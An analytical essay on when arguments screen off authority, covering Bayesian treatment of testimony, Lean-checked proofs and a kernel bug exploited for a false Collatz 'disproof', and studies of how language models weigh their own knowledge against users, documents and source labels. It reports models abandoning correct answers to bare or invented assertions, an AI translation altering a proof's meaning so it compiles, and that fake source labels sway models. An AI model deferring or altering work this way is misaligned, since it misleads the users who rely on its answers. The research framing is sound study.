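True claims tend to have better arguments, and experts form their beliefs by examining those arguments. Write T for the claim being true, A for there being a good argument for it, and E for the expert believing it. The screening-off claim is then

P(T | A, E) = P(T | A)

The proof takes one step. By Bayes' theorem,

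P(T | A, E) = P(T | A) × P(E | A, T) / P(E | A)

In this chain the expert responds to the truth only through the argument, so P(E | A, T) equals P(E | A) and the fraction is 1. Swapping A and E gives the fraction P(A | E, T) / P(A | E). This is usually more than 1 because, even among claims an expert believes, true ones more often have good arguments.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. Good arguments exist for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the expert believes 90% of the claims that have good arguments and 10% of the others. Her belief alone raises the claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.74. If Arthur then examines the arguments, the probability rises to 0.80 if they are good and falls to 0.20 if they aren't. If he starts with a good argument, the probability is already 0.80 and should stay there whether or not the expert agrees.

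### Objections to the chain

One commenter objected that by rearranging a few words he could argue just as plausibly that authority screens off argument. That is false in Yudkowsky's chain, which assumes that the expert's belief comes from the argument. But an expert may form the belief first. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance and only afterwards think of features to mention in her report. Someone who already knows what she believes may then learn nothing more from her stated reasons.

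In Grundmann's defence of deference, the order again reverses, and the expert's verdict screens off the layperson's own reasons. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, because in both cases the fuller body of evidence screens off whatever depends on it. Grundmann's expert has considered everything the layperson knows and more, while Arthur, in Yudkowsky's example, has heard everything the expert knows.

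Another commenter pointed out that "argument" in the diagram covers both the considerations that convinced the expert and the argument she gives the listener, and that only the first screens off her belief. In the discussion below *Argument Screens Off Authority*, another commenter added that full technical cases are rare and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people generally trust authority too much where they could partly judge the arguments, so they would do well to rely more on argument. He made an exception for global warming, where there are so many observations that a layperson who tries to check them will do even worse than one who tries to pick the right authority.

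He gave no data for the claim about what people generally do, and a reader who replied 17 years later thought that much of the American public now makes the opposite mistake.

Yudkowsky concedes at the end of the post that a good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence, and that hearing the evidence a lesser authority considered can't make up for what they missed. Judging a single step of an argument may also take intuitions that come from thirty years of practice. He would give slightly more credence to a statement about probability theory from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he had also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and Jaynes's experience didn't matter there because anyone can check algebra.

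### How well the listener can check

Yudkowsky assumes that Arthur can follow the technical arguments, since "otherwise they're just impressive noises." Most listeners understand such arguments only partly, and a short calculation shows what difference this makes.

Suppose 90% of an expert's arguments are sound and 20% of a stranger's are. A listener examines each argument and passes every sound one, but some flawed ones get past him too. If s is the share of a source's arguments that are sound and f is the share of flawed arguments that pass, then

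P(sound | passes) = s / (s + (1 − s) × f)

With f at 30%, the expert's figure is 0.9 / 0.93, or 0.97, and the stranger's is 0.2 / 0.44, or 0.45.

| Flawed arguments that pass | Expert's passing argument is sound | Stranger's passing argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no checking) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.999 | 0.96 |

Reputation matters less as checking improves. A listener who catches only 70% of flaws should still doubt the stranger's argument after it passes, while one who catches 99% can believe it for most purposes without asking who wrote it. Reputation still matters, though, because checking multiplies both sources' odds by the same factor, 1/f, so the expert's odds stay 36 times the stranger's however good the check is. In the last row, about one in 900 of the expert's passing arguments is flawed, compared with one in 26 of the stranger's.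 A hospital choosing a dose can't ignore that difference.

A listener who doesn't understand the subject well will also reject some sound arguments. If he accepts 60% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones, the stranger's figure rises only from 0.20 to 0.33. If he accepts both kinds at the same rate, the figure stays at 0.20 and he can rely only on reputation.

An assistant can check some claims on a page better than others. It may catch nearly every arithmetic error but very few mistakes about whether a chemical test would detect a given toxin. It should therefore ignore the author's reputation when assessing the arithmetic and give it a lot of weight when assessing the claim about the test. This only works if the assistant checks the claims it can, and models sometimes don't.

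### A proof that a computer checks

Mathematics can bring f very close to zero. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that a computer usually does it. Lean is a popular language for writing such proofs, and its kernel is the part of the software that checks them.

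On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any referee to read. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled it, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the individual checks. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and one of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in 28 minutes.

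None of this depended on the author's reputation. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as code that deliberately tries to trick the user, and recommends its strictest checks for them. The checkers could assume a very low s and rely on a tiny f. Even if only one in a thousand proofs from such a source were sound, a proof that passed a check that let through one flawed proof in a million would have a 0.999 probability of being sound.

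A reader of a proof checked in Lean still has to trust the statement and the checker. Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It asserts that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

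The Riemann hypothesis is one of the easier cases. Its formal statement takes two lines: if the zeta function is zero at an input other than 1 or a negative even integer, the real part of that input is 1/2. A reader also has to trust the definition of the zeta function, but the statement and the definition are both in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts have vetted them. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported on the formal statement more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. By contrast, a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and at the time of the Xena post, the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

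A formal proof also doesn't show that a prose version of the argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change its meaning to get something that compiles. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. This mismatch doesn't affect the Lean theorem, but a reader who accepts the written argument because of a "checked in Lean" label is relying on reputation again.

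In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which checks proofs. It also passed nanoda, an independent checker, because of a different bug. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, argues that independent checking still works, since fooling both programs took two unrelated bugs and the nanoda bug had already been fixed in newer versions. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more skeptical. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

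Goldman's point about followers applies to software too. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because that part of its code was ported from the kernel, so its agreement would have added very little. Even nanoda's agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the false proof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the part the kernel failed to inspect. Two checkers that rarely make the same mistake by accident can still both fail if someone looks for an input that both wrongly accept.

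Lean's developers responded with a checker that has been formally proved never to accept a proof of a false statement. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how he built it, with AI doing much of the work, and how the community used it when the Riemann proof appeared. The checker's correctness proof still assumes that set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it. Compiler bugs could also cause errors, so Breitner used AI to translate the checker into a second programming language, where the same compiler bug is very unlikely to recur (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The Riemann proof passed both versions.

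Most people who believe the result haven't run any of these programs, so for them the certificate is testimony from the Lean community. But Sutherland published the files and commands, so anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check without trusting him.

### Evidence that the listener can't check

Hardly any everyday arguments are like this. A typical one reports evidence, such as "fifty experiments found no side effects", and the listener has no way of confirming that the experiments took place. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, model this situation with three variables: whether the hypothesis H is true, whether the source is reliable, and what the source reports. The probability of the report if H is true is

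P(report | H) = P(report | H, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | H, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

The same formula with "not H" in place of H gives the probability of the report if H is false. The ratio of the two probabilities determines how much the report should change the listener's confidence in H.

A source's reliability multiplies the strength of its evidence instead of adding a fixed bonus, which limits how far a doubtful source can raise a listener's confidence. Suppose a source reports evidence that would prove a hypothesis H if genuine. The listener thinks the source is 60% likely to be reliable, and that an unreliable source would make the same report half the time whether or not H is true. The report then has probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. A listener who gave H a probability of 0.5 before the report should raise it to 0.8, and a more impressive story from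 the same source should not raise it further.

This is consistent with screening off. Arthur looked up Charles's references and they checked out, so he had the evidence itself. A listener who hasn't looked them up has only Charles's word that they exist.

Hahn and her colleagues tested whether people combine source and content in this way. In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues in which, for instance, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because one experiment, or fifty, found no side effects. Dave had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from excitingnews@wowee.com. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be. Both the source and the number of experiments clearly affected the ratings, and fifty experiments reported in *Science* scored higher than adding the two effects together would predict, which fits the model.

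The second experiment measured how much 120 undergraduates changed their own minds about whether an energy drink would give them energy. They read one of three messages, attributed to either a consumer watchdog or the same spam address. The strong message cited ingredients and independent tests, the weaker one quoted athletes, and the very weak one described the drink's orange color and tingling bubbles. The watchdog was significantly more persuasive than the spam address only when the message quoted athletes, and the very weak message had little effect from either source.

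More worryingly, the source made no significant difference for the strong message, even though the students couldn't check the test results and a spammer can make up statistics as easily as quotes. Hahn and colleagues consider this compatible with their model, and with only 20 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But the technical detail may also have made the message feel like an argument the students had verified.

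### When an appeal to authority is reasonable

Hahn and her colleagues think that arguments of the same form can be strong or weak depending on their content. They therefore object to classifying arguments as fallacies by form alone, as logic textbooks often do with the appeal to authority. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a bad argument. "This drug is safe, because the *Lancet* has reported 50 studies that failed to find side effects" has the same form but is fairly good.

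*The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) models "an expert says so" in a similar way, with the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness as separate variables. An expert's assertion is evidence to the extent that she would be more likely to make it if it were true than if it were false. She needs both qualities, because an honest person who knows nothing about a plant is about as likely to call it toxic whether or not it is, and so is a toxicologist whose employer has told her what to conclude. In two experiments, the model broadly matched people's ratings of how convincing such appeals were.

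On this account, a cat owner can reasonably believe the veterinary association when it lists a plant as toxic without giving reasons, if vets would probably not have listed a safe plant. But if the owner has fully checked evidence that the association also relied on, it would be unreasonable to keep citing the listing against that evidence, because that would count the same evidence twice.

Bayesian models can also support the inference Goldman described, from the quality of an argument to the expertise of the person who gives it.

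### Arguments that leave things out

The checking calculation assumes that flaws occur at random, but a persuader can choose them. Suppose a listener passes only 1% of flawed arguments, and a stranger with no sound argument writes a hundred flawed ones and tests them on someone similar to the listener. If each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 0.63. If any stranger without a sound argument would do this, the listener should give an argument that passes his check a 0.28 probability of being sound, not 0.96.

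An argument can also mislead without containing any flaw that the listener could find. Suppose a study of the houseplant would find no harm 80% of the time if the plant were safe and 30% of the time if it were toxic. The unknown author cites three studies that found no harm, and a toxicologist who checked the citations would find no mistake. If these are the only studies, they favour safety by (0.8/0.3)³, or about 19 to 1, and a reader who thought the plant 50% likely to be safe should now think it 95% likely. But if the author picked them from twenty studies, there would be a 96% chance of finding three favourable ones even if the plant were toxic, so the same citations should raise the reader's estimate only to 51%.

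The commenter who answered Yudkowsky after 17 years wrote that popular cranks explain things better than most experts and get more practice at debating, and that experts often overlook their own best counterarguments. The audience believes it understands enough to judge, so it doesn't rely on reputation when it should. One flaw can invalidate an argument, and someone who checks only part of the argument may miss it.

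A listener can sometimes learn from what a source leaves out, especially when the source is well informed. In work that Hahn and her colleagues describe, people read a reference letter for a university applicant that praised him only for being punctual and polite. Such a letter should lower the reader's opinion of him if the referee knew him well, because that referee would have mentioned any ability he had, but it should have little effect if the referee hardly knew him. Similarly, if a toxicologist argued that the houseplant was safe and never mentioned a chemical analysis, a reader should wonder why, whereas an anonymous blogger might not have known of one.

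The unknown author's page cites analyses and also claims that every published poisoning concerns the other plant. An assistant can easily test that claim by searching for a counterexample, since a single report that reliably identifies this plant would refute it. If a good search finds none, the argument is much stronger than when the assistant first read it. The association might still know of cases that its members treated but never published, so its one-line listing should keep some weight. The assistant could suggest that the user ask the association what the listing is based on.

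## A model's own knowledge against a document and a user

An assistant probably has an answer from training before it reads either page about the houseplant, and the user may have suggested another. Hume's rule for weighing reports, from his 1748 essay *Of Miracles*, applies when these answers conflict.

### Hume's rule in numbers

Hume wrote that a wise person "proportions his belief to the evidence". When a witness reports something unusual, that means using past experience to weigh how often such witnesses tell the truth against how rarely such events happen. Testimony can therefore establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

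Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and a source that is right 99% of the time says it is true. Out of 100,000 such claims, 100 are true and the source affirms 99 of them. The other 99,900 are false, and the source wrongly affirms 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 claims it affirms are true:

P(true | source says so) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

So the probability that the claim is true is about 9%. The source would have to be right 99.9% of the time to raise it to 50%, because a false report would then be as improbable as the event. A second, independent source that is right 99% of the time would raise the probability from 9% to 91%.

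Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, credits Hume with noticing what is now called the base rate fallacy, the mistake of considering how reliable a test or witness is but ignoring how rare the reported thing is. But he shows that the rule fails for claims that can be wrong in many ways. Suppose a newspaper reports the winner of a 1,000-ticket lottery, gets it right 99% of the time, and says that ticket 718 won. The prior is again 1 in 1,000, yet a reader should be 99% confident, because a careless mistake would name ticket 718 only once in 999 times. Millican's repaired rule therefore compares the probability of the event with the probability of that specific false report. Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, notes that Richard Price, who had Thomas Bayes's essay on probability published, raised a similar lottery objection in the eighteenth century.

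Whether a plant is toxic is a yes-or-no question, so the 9% calculation applies to it. An assistant can believe a page that gives the exact date of a discovery even if it had put the chance of that date below 1 in 1,000. Price did accept that improbability counts against a report when it tempts people to deceive, and a miracle cure is more tempting to invent than a date.

Hume accepted that, under his rule, an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly", because nothing in the prince's experience resembled frost. A language model is in a similar position when it reads reports of events after its training.

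The arithmetic for the novice's hunch and the expert's word also covers the more common case in which a reader has one answer and a source gives another. If the reader is right with probability p and the source with probability r, the reader should switch whenever r is greater than p, provided their errors are independent and neither favours a particular wrong answer. A model can apply this rule only if it has some idea of its own accuracy.

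### From swapped names to coherent counter-evidence

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, ran an influential early test of whether models answer from a document or from their own knowledge when the two conflict. They took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced the answer with another name, for example changing Germany to Taiwan in a passage about the United States declaring war in 1917. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly from the original passage. A model trained on one set of questions seldom gave the swapped answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases. A model trained on news questions gave the original answer in up to 75%. Among models ranging from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, larger ones gave the original answer more often.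 Training on swapped passages almost eliminated these returns to the original answer.

Longpre and colleagues considered the swapped answer ideal because they wanted systems to keep up with changing facts. That makes sense for a question about who holds an office today. But Hume's rule implies that a reader who knows the United States fought Germany should conclude that the passage contains an error. Sticking to memorised answers is therefore a fault only where the memory is less reliable than the document.

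The result also depended on giving the model a single passage. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found little reliance on memorised answers when models received several retrieved passages.

Swapping a name can also make a passage incoherent. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al., 2024) instead gave models coherent counter-evidence, which they readily accepted over what they had learned in training. When the evidence was mixed and some of it supported a model's own answer, the models favoured that answer. This resembles confirmation bias, though it may be partly reasonable, because two equally good documents that disagree cancel out and leave readers with what they already believed.

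### A user and a document at once

These experiments set a model's knowledge against documents, while separate research on sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) set it against users. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied all three together in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, none of which were among the strongest available at the end of 2026. The models answered 1,221 commonsense questions and 1,319 school maths problems, all multiple choice.

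Each model saw every question in 13 versions. One version had no assertion, four had a single right or wrong assertion from either a user or a document, and eight had one assertion from each, covering every combination of right and wrong in both orders. For example, one question asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the right answer is a bank. A misleading user says "The answer is department store, I assume", and a misleading document reads "The answer is department store, documents say." Neither gives reasons, so the experiment measures almost only the effect of the source label.

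To measure reliance, Li and colleagues estimated how much a correct answer from each source multiplied the odds of a correct final answer. For GPT-4o on the commonsense questions, the odds rose about 70-fold when the model already knew the answer, 10.5-fold when the document was correct and 7.9-fold when the user was correct. Dividing each figure by the sum of the three gives a reliance of 79% on the model's own knowledge, 12% on the document and 9% on the user.

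The 79% probably overstates how much GPT-4o relies on its own knowledge. The figure for the model's own knowledge compares having the right answer with having a wrong one, while the figures for the user and the document compare a correct assertion with no assertion. The comparison between users and documents doesn't have this problem.

In 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, the document had more influence than the user. The user's influence averaged 0.9 times the document's and ranged from 0.43 to 1.55 times. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, shifted influence toward the document. The ratio fell from 1.19, a preference for users, to 0.85 in the Llama family, and from 0.95 to 0.84 in the Qwen3 family.

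The preference may partly reflect wording, because the simulated users often hedged ("I assume", "I suppose"), while the documents mostly stated or indicated things. Hedging is unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap was about as large on the maths problems, where users used phrases like "I calculate". But the gap nearly disappeared on both question sets when the assertion was a full sentence about the question, followed by "from what I recall" or "according to recent findings".

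The order of the two assertions mattered more than their source. On the commonsense questions, median reliance was 36% on the document and 20% on the user when the document came last, just before the question. When the user's assertion came last, reliance was 22% on the document and 29% on the user. In the study of conflicting texts described earlier, models favoured whichever text came first, so the direction of the order effect differs between the two studies.

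Some of the variation in self-reliance is sensible. Before post-training, Llama 3 8B got 32% of the four-option maths problems right unaided, barely better than guessing, and it relied on itself for only 7%. Deferring was sensible because almost any source would have been right more often. But the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B did about as badly, with 34%, and relied on itself for 57%.

The most encouraging result comes from Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. Averaged over the six model sizes, the user had about 0.6 times the document's influence on commonsense questions but almost exactly the same influence as the document on maths problems. This is roughly what screening off predicts, because knowing who proposed an answer adds little when the model can work it out, and commonsense questions offer less to work out.

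### Telling right assertions from wrong ones

Li and colleagues used the versions with a single assertion to test whether models could tell helpful assertions from harmful ones. They measured resistance, which is how often a model keeps its correct answer when a source asserts a wrong one, and receptiveness, which is how often it gives up a wrong answer when a source asserts the correct one. Average resistance was only 31% to 41%, depending on the questions and the source, while average receptiveness was 78% to 90%. Between 67% and 96% of models were what Li and colleagues call impressionable, meaning their resistance was below 50% and their receptiveness above 50%.

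The test was hard because the wrong assertion was always the wrong answer that the model found most plausible. The assertions also came without reasons, so a model could judge them only by how sure it was of its own answer. Still, many of the models answered about 80% of the commonsense questions correctly unaided, and a model that accurate shouldn't abandon most of its correct answers because of an unnamed document.

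Li and colleagues then fine-tuned two models, training them further on a small set of examples. They trained one version of each model on plain questions only and the other on a mixture in which 70% of the questions came with right, wrong or conflicting assertions. For Qwen3-8B, the mixture raised resistance from 18% to 67%, but receptiveness fell from 92% to 65%. For Llama 3 8B, resistance rose from 25% to 59% and receptiveness fell from 86% to 65%.

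Fine-tuning on the mixture improved Qwen3-8B's judgement about which assertions to accept, but much of the extra resistance came from accepting fewer assertions overall. If a model accepted assertions at a fixed rate regardless of what it knew, its resistance and receptiveness would add up to about 100%. Qwen3-8B's total was 110% before fine-tuning, so it hardly discriminated between assertions, and the mixture raised the total to 132%.

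Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the sources are right. The first two rows below are accuracies from the experiment, and the last two are weighted averages of them.

| Qwen3-8B's accuracy | Before fine-tuning | Plain questions | Mixed assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assertions right | 97% | 97% | 90% |
| All assertions wrong | 11% | 21% | 52% |
| Assertions right half the time | 54% | 59% | 71% |
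| Assertions right 90% of the time | 88% | 89% | 86% |

The mixture beats the original model only if more than about 15% of the information in its sources is wrong. An assistant that reads mostly good references would do slightly better without it, while one that reads the open web might benefit a great deal. Both versions were also trained on questions from the same two collections as the test, so it is unclear how well the new caution would carry over to long documents or real conversations.

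A simple instruction also helped. When Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B in thinking mode to use only its own knowledge, its resistance rose from 45% to 57% and it remained as receptive to corrections as before, although a model that followed the instruction strictly would have ignored the corrections too.

### Confidence under good and bad evidence

A model can keep its answer but become less confident in it, as Hume's rule often requires. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o how confident they were before and after reading various kinds of evidence. Supporting evidence raised confidence and usually accuracy. On science questions, GPT-4o's confidence rose from 92.5% to 98.6%, and its accuracy rose from 73% to 91.5%.

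Other kinds of evidence had less sensible effects. Conflicting passages lowered GPT-4o's confidence on the science questions to 87.5% and its accuracy to 67.5%. But on maths problems, faulty reasoning raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. This is confidence in the model's final answer, so the model had probably adopted the faulty reasoning and was confident in the result. Irrelevant passages lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence on the science questions from 85% to 71%, though they should have made no difference. When a passage contained both the correct statements and negated versions of about half of them, the model was as confident as with the correct ones alone.

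Kim and colleagues also varied the credibility of the evidence by attributing support for the correct answer either to a highly reputable source or to an individual or anonymous online post. Both models stated higher confidence when the source was reputable, as they should, but their accuracy didn't always improve. Every source in this test supported the correct answer, so the test doesn't show whether a good reputation would lead the models to accept a false one.

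### Nine experts who may not exist

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and morality, with 300 of each type. They added to the prompt that the user had asked either friends, domain experts or other language models, and that all of those asked (one, three, five or nine) had given the same answer. That answer was right half the time, regardless of the supposed source.

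When nine experts gave a wrong answer, the models followed them on 37% of the reading questions, compared with 16% when nine other language models gave it. The figures were 39% and 16% for reasoning questions, and 64% and 39% for moral questions, where the "correct" answer is debatable. Friends had about as much influence as language models. Without others' opinions, the models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong, so they would have given some of these wrong answers anyway. The experts' opinion therefore added about 25 percentage points of error, and the other language models' opinion added only a few.

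A second experiment set one human against one language model. Answers changed on only 4% to 13% of questions. When the human was an expert, 81% to 95% of those changes were towards the expert's answer. When the human was a friend, most were towards the language model's answer.

Deferring to nine experts can be reasonable. Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how much a unanimous wrong answer shifted the probabilities that Llama 3.3 70B gave to "yes" and "no" on the reading questions. Nine experts multiplied the odds of their answer by about 2,900, nine language models by 40 and nine friends by 10. Nine independent experts who were each right only 71% of the time would justify a factor of 2,900, and real experts would probably do better than that on a question about a short passage.

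But the model had only a user's claim that the experts existed and agreed. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the user made the panel up, and that an invented panel is as likely to back the wrong answer as the right one. Even if a real panel is never wrong, the user's report is then at most 39 times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong (0.975/0.025). A factor of 2,900 would require the chance that the user invented the panel to be below about 1 in 1,400. If the model's probabilities reflect anything like belief, it gave the experts about the right weight but trusted the user's report of them far too much.

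Models don't always follow the source labelled an expert, though. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), when asked about trust, models favoured human experts over algorithms. But when they were shown how each had performed and had to choose one to rely on, they tended to choose the algorithm. Even on predicting heart disease, where they favoured algorithms least, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the human 35%. Several models chose a strong algorithm more readily than an equally strong human, so past performance doesn't fully explain the preference. The study tested old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3, but it suggests that a model's stated trust is a poor guide to which source it will follow.

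### A presumption without the monitoring

Much of this resembles non-reductionist trust. The models in Li and colleagues' experiment accepted bare assertions from sources they had no information about, as a traveller accepts directions from a passer-by. But non-reductionists drop the presumption of trust when the hearer has an undefeated defeater (a reason for doubt that nothing else overrides), and a hearer's own contrary belief is normally one. A traveller who knows the town shouldn't follow directions that lead away from the hotel. A model that gives up most of its correct answers to unnamed documents shows the gullibility that reductionists fear and that non-reductionists say they don't defend. The best excuse for the models is that they often had low confidence in their own answers, which gave them only a weak reason to reject the documents.

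The effect of the labels fits reductionism better, since a hearer who trusts experts more than friends seems to have reasons for treating them differently. Those reasons may be good, but they concern experts in general, and the models applied them to panels that were right half the time. The models could not have learned the panels' accuracy from the prompts, so trusting experts was less of a mistake than trusting the label so completely.

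A user's statement is testimony too, and deferring to it isn't always sycophancy. Social psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, where they give in to pressure to agree. A model that treated the user as a witness would defer to a nurse on wound care more than to a ten-year-old, while a model that had only learned to please would defer to both about equally. The users in Li and colleagues' experiment had no traits, so the experiment can't distinguish these two kinds of deference. Post-training shifted weight from users towards documents, which is a little surprising if it mainly teaches models to please. But the ratio measures only the weight given to users relative to documents, so it can fall while deference to users stays high.

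For general facts, it is often reasonable to trust documents more than users, since many documents have been reviewed by an editor and a user who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer. But "documents" includes both the veterinary association's list and the unknown author's page. Under the rule comparing r with p, how much to trust a document depends on how often documents of its kind are right, not on where it appears in the prompt.

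An assistant should reverse this preference for facts about the user's own life. Suppose the association's listing leads an assistant to put the chance that the houseplant is toxic at 95%, and the user then says that her cat chewed a leaf last week and stayed well. The assistant should believe her, because she is the best source on her own cat. But if half of all cats that chew a toxic plant show no symptoms, and every cat that chews a safe one stays well, her report only halves the odds of toxicity, from 19:1 to 9.5:1. The probability falls to about 90%, so the assistant should still tell her to move the plant.

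## The same fact under different source labels

If an assistant should trust documents according to how often their kind is right, it has to treat different kinds differently. Ordinary questions can't test whether models do this, because a model may already know the answer and a government page differs from a social media post in far more than its label. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided both problems by asking about people and places that don't exist and presenting every source's information in the same plain table, so that only the source label could favour one side.

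### Two birth dates for one invented woman

One of their questions concerns Sarah Kim, a fictional small business owner. The model sees two tables of facts about her, such as her height and education, that differ only in her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in the first and 14 August 1987 in the second. The first table is labelled "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", and the second might be labelled with a username such as @GrantedMortal7505. The model has to pick one date.

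Schuster and colleagues built 7,440 such pairs from 373 invented people, buildings, events and other entities. They altered one attribute at a time, moving most numbers by up to 20% and exact dates by up to a year, and one of the researchers checked every altered value by hand. Without source labels, the 13 models they tested chose the altered value between 49% and 54% of the time, so neither value looked more believable. The sources were also invented, and were of four types: government agencies, newspapers, social media users and named individuals.

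To measure the effect of a label, they compared the probabilities a model gives to the two answers with and without labels:

source preference = P(the source's value | labelled tables) − P(the source's value | unlabelled tables)

Many models also favour whichever table comes first (or second), so every pair appeared in both orders. Suppose a model leans towards the first table, and the registry says 1986:

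| Order | P(1986) without labels | P(1986) with labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry's table first | 0.70 | 0.82 | +12 points |
| Registry's table second | 0.30 | 0.48 | +18 points |

The source preference for the registry is the average change, 15 points. It measures how far the label shifts the model, not which answer the model chooses, since this model would still narrowly choose 1987 in the second order. The label can have little effect on a model that always picks the first table. Models with a stronger tendency to choose by position did show weaker source preferences, so the measured preferences are probably too small.

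### Which labels win

All 13 models favoured a labelled table over one marked "No source available". When both tables had labels, 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Overall, the models ranked government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. This ranking stayed the same when Schuster and colleagues reworded the instructions, changed the answer symbols or drew less attention to the sources.

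It is reasonable for the model to rely on the source's reputation here, because there is no argument for it to check. A civil registry also has better access to birth dates than a stranger on social media. But the experiment matched government agencies to each type of entity, while the newspapers and usernames were generic, so part of the government's lead in the ranking may come from having the right agency for the question.

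Popularity also mattered. All the models leaned towards newspapers with a circulation of at least 25,000 over those with at most 5,000. They also leaned towards users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100, though a large following is weak evidence that someone knows a stranger's date of birth. The newspaper preference disappeared when the same figures appeared as article ID numbers, so it wasn't just a response to larger numbers.

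Personal details had much less influence. Most models slightly favoured people with academic titles, older people, women, and newspapers from the same region as the subject. Humans also find speakers with titles more credible, but some of the human studies that Schuster and colleagues cite found that people trust men more than women.

They decline to say how models ought to rank sources. Institutions can fall under the control of the interests they regulate, and members of a marginalised group may know more than the official account of what happened to them. In a 1951 experiment, American participants trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines, and a fixed rule that ranks newspapers above individuals would have put those two sources in the wrong order.

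A source label is also easy to fake. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes the weight models give to evidence even when nothing in the text authenticates the claim. If a model gives more weight to evidence labeled "Civil Registry", anyone who can add that label can get more weight for their own claims.

### Knowing which source is better and using it

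Models' stated trust in experts and algorithms poorly predicted which they followed. Schuster and colleagues looked for the same gap by asking questions such as "Who would you rate higher in terms of credibility?", followed by two names and no tables. They tested 15 contrasts between sources in each of the 13 models, for a total of 195 comparisons. In 139, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its behaviour but stronger. In 38, the model's stated preference and the preference it showed when answering questions were both significant but in opposite directions. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B rated older people as more credible than younger ones but followed the younger ones.

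Newer models show a larger gap between knowledge and behaviour. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models the track records of two sources that disagreed. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. They asked separately which source had the better record and which answer the evidence supported, then swapped the records to see whether the answer to the second question changed.

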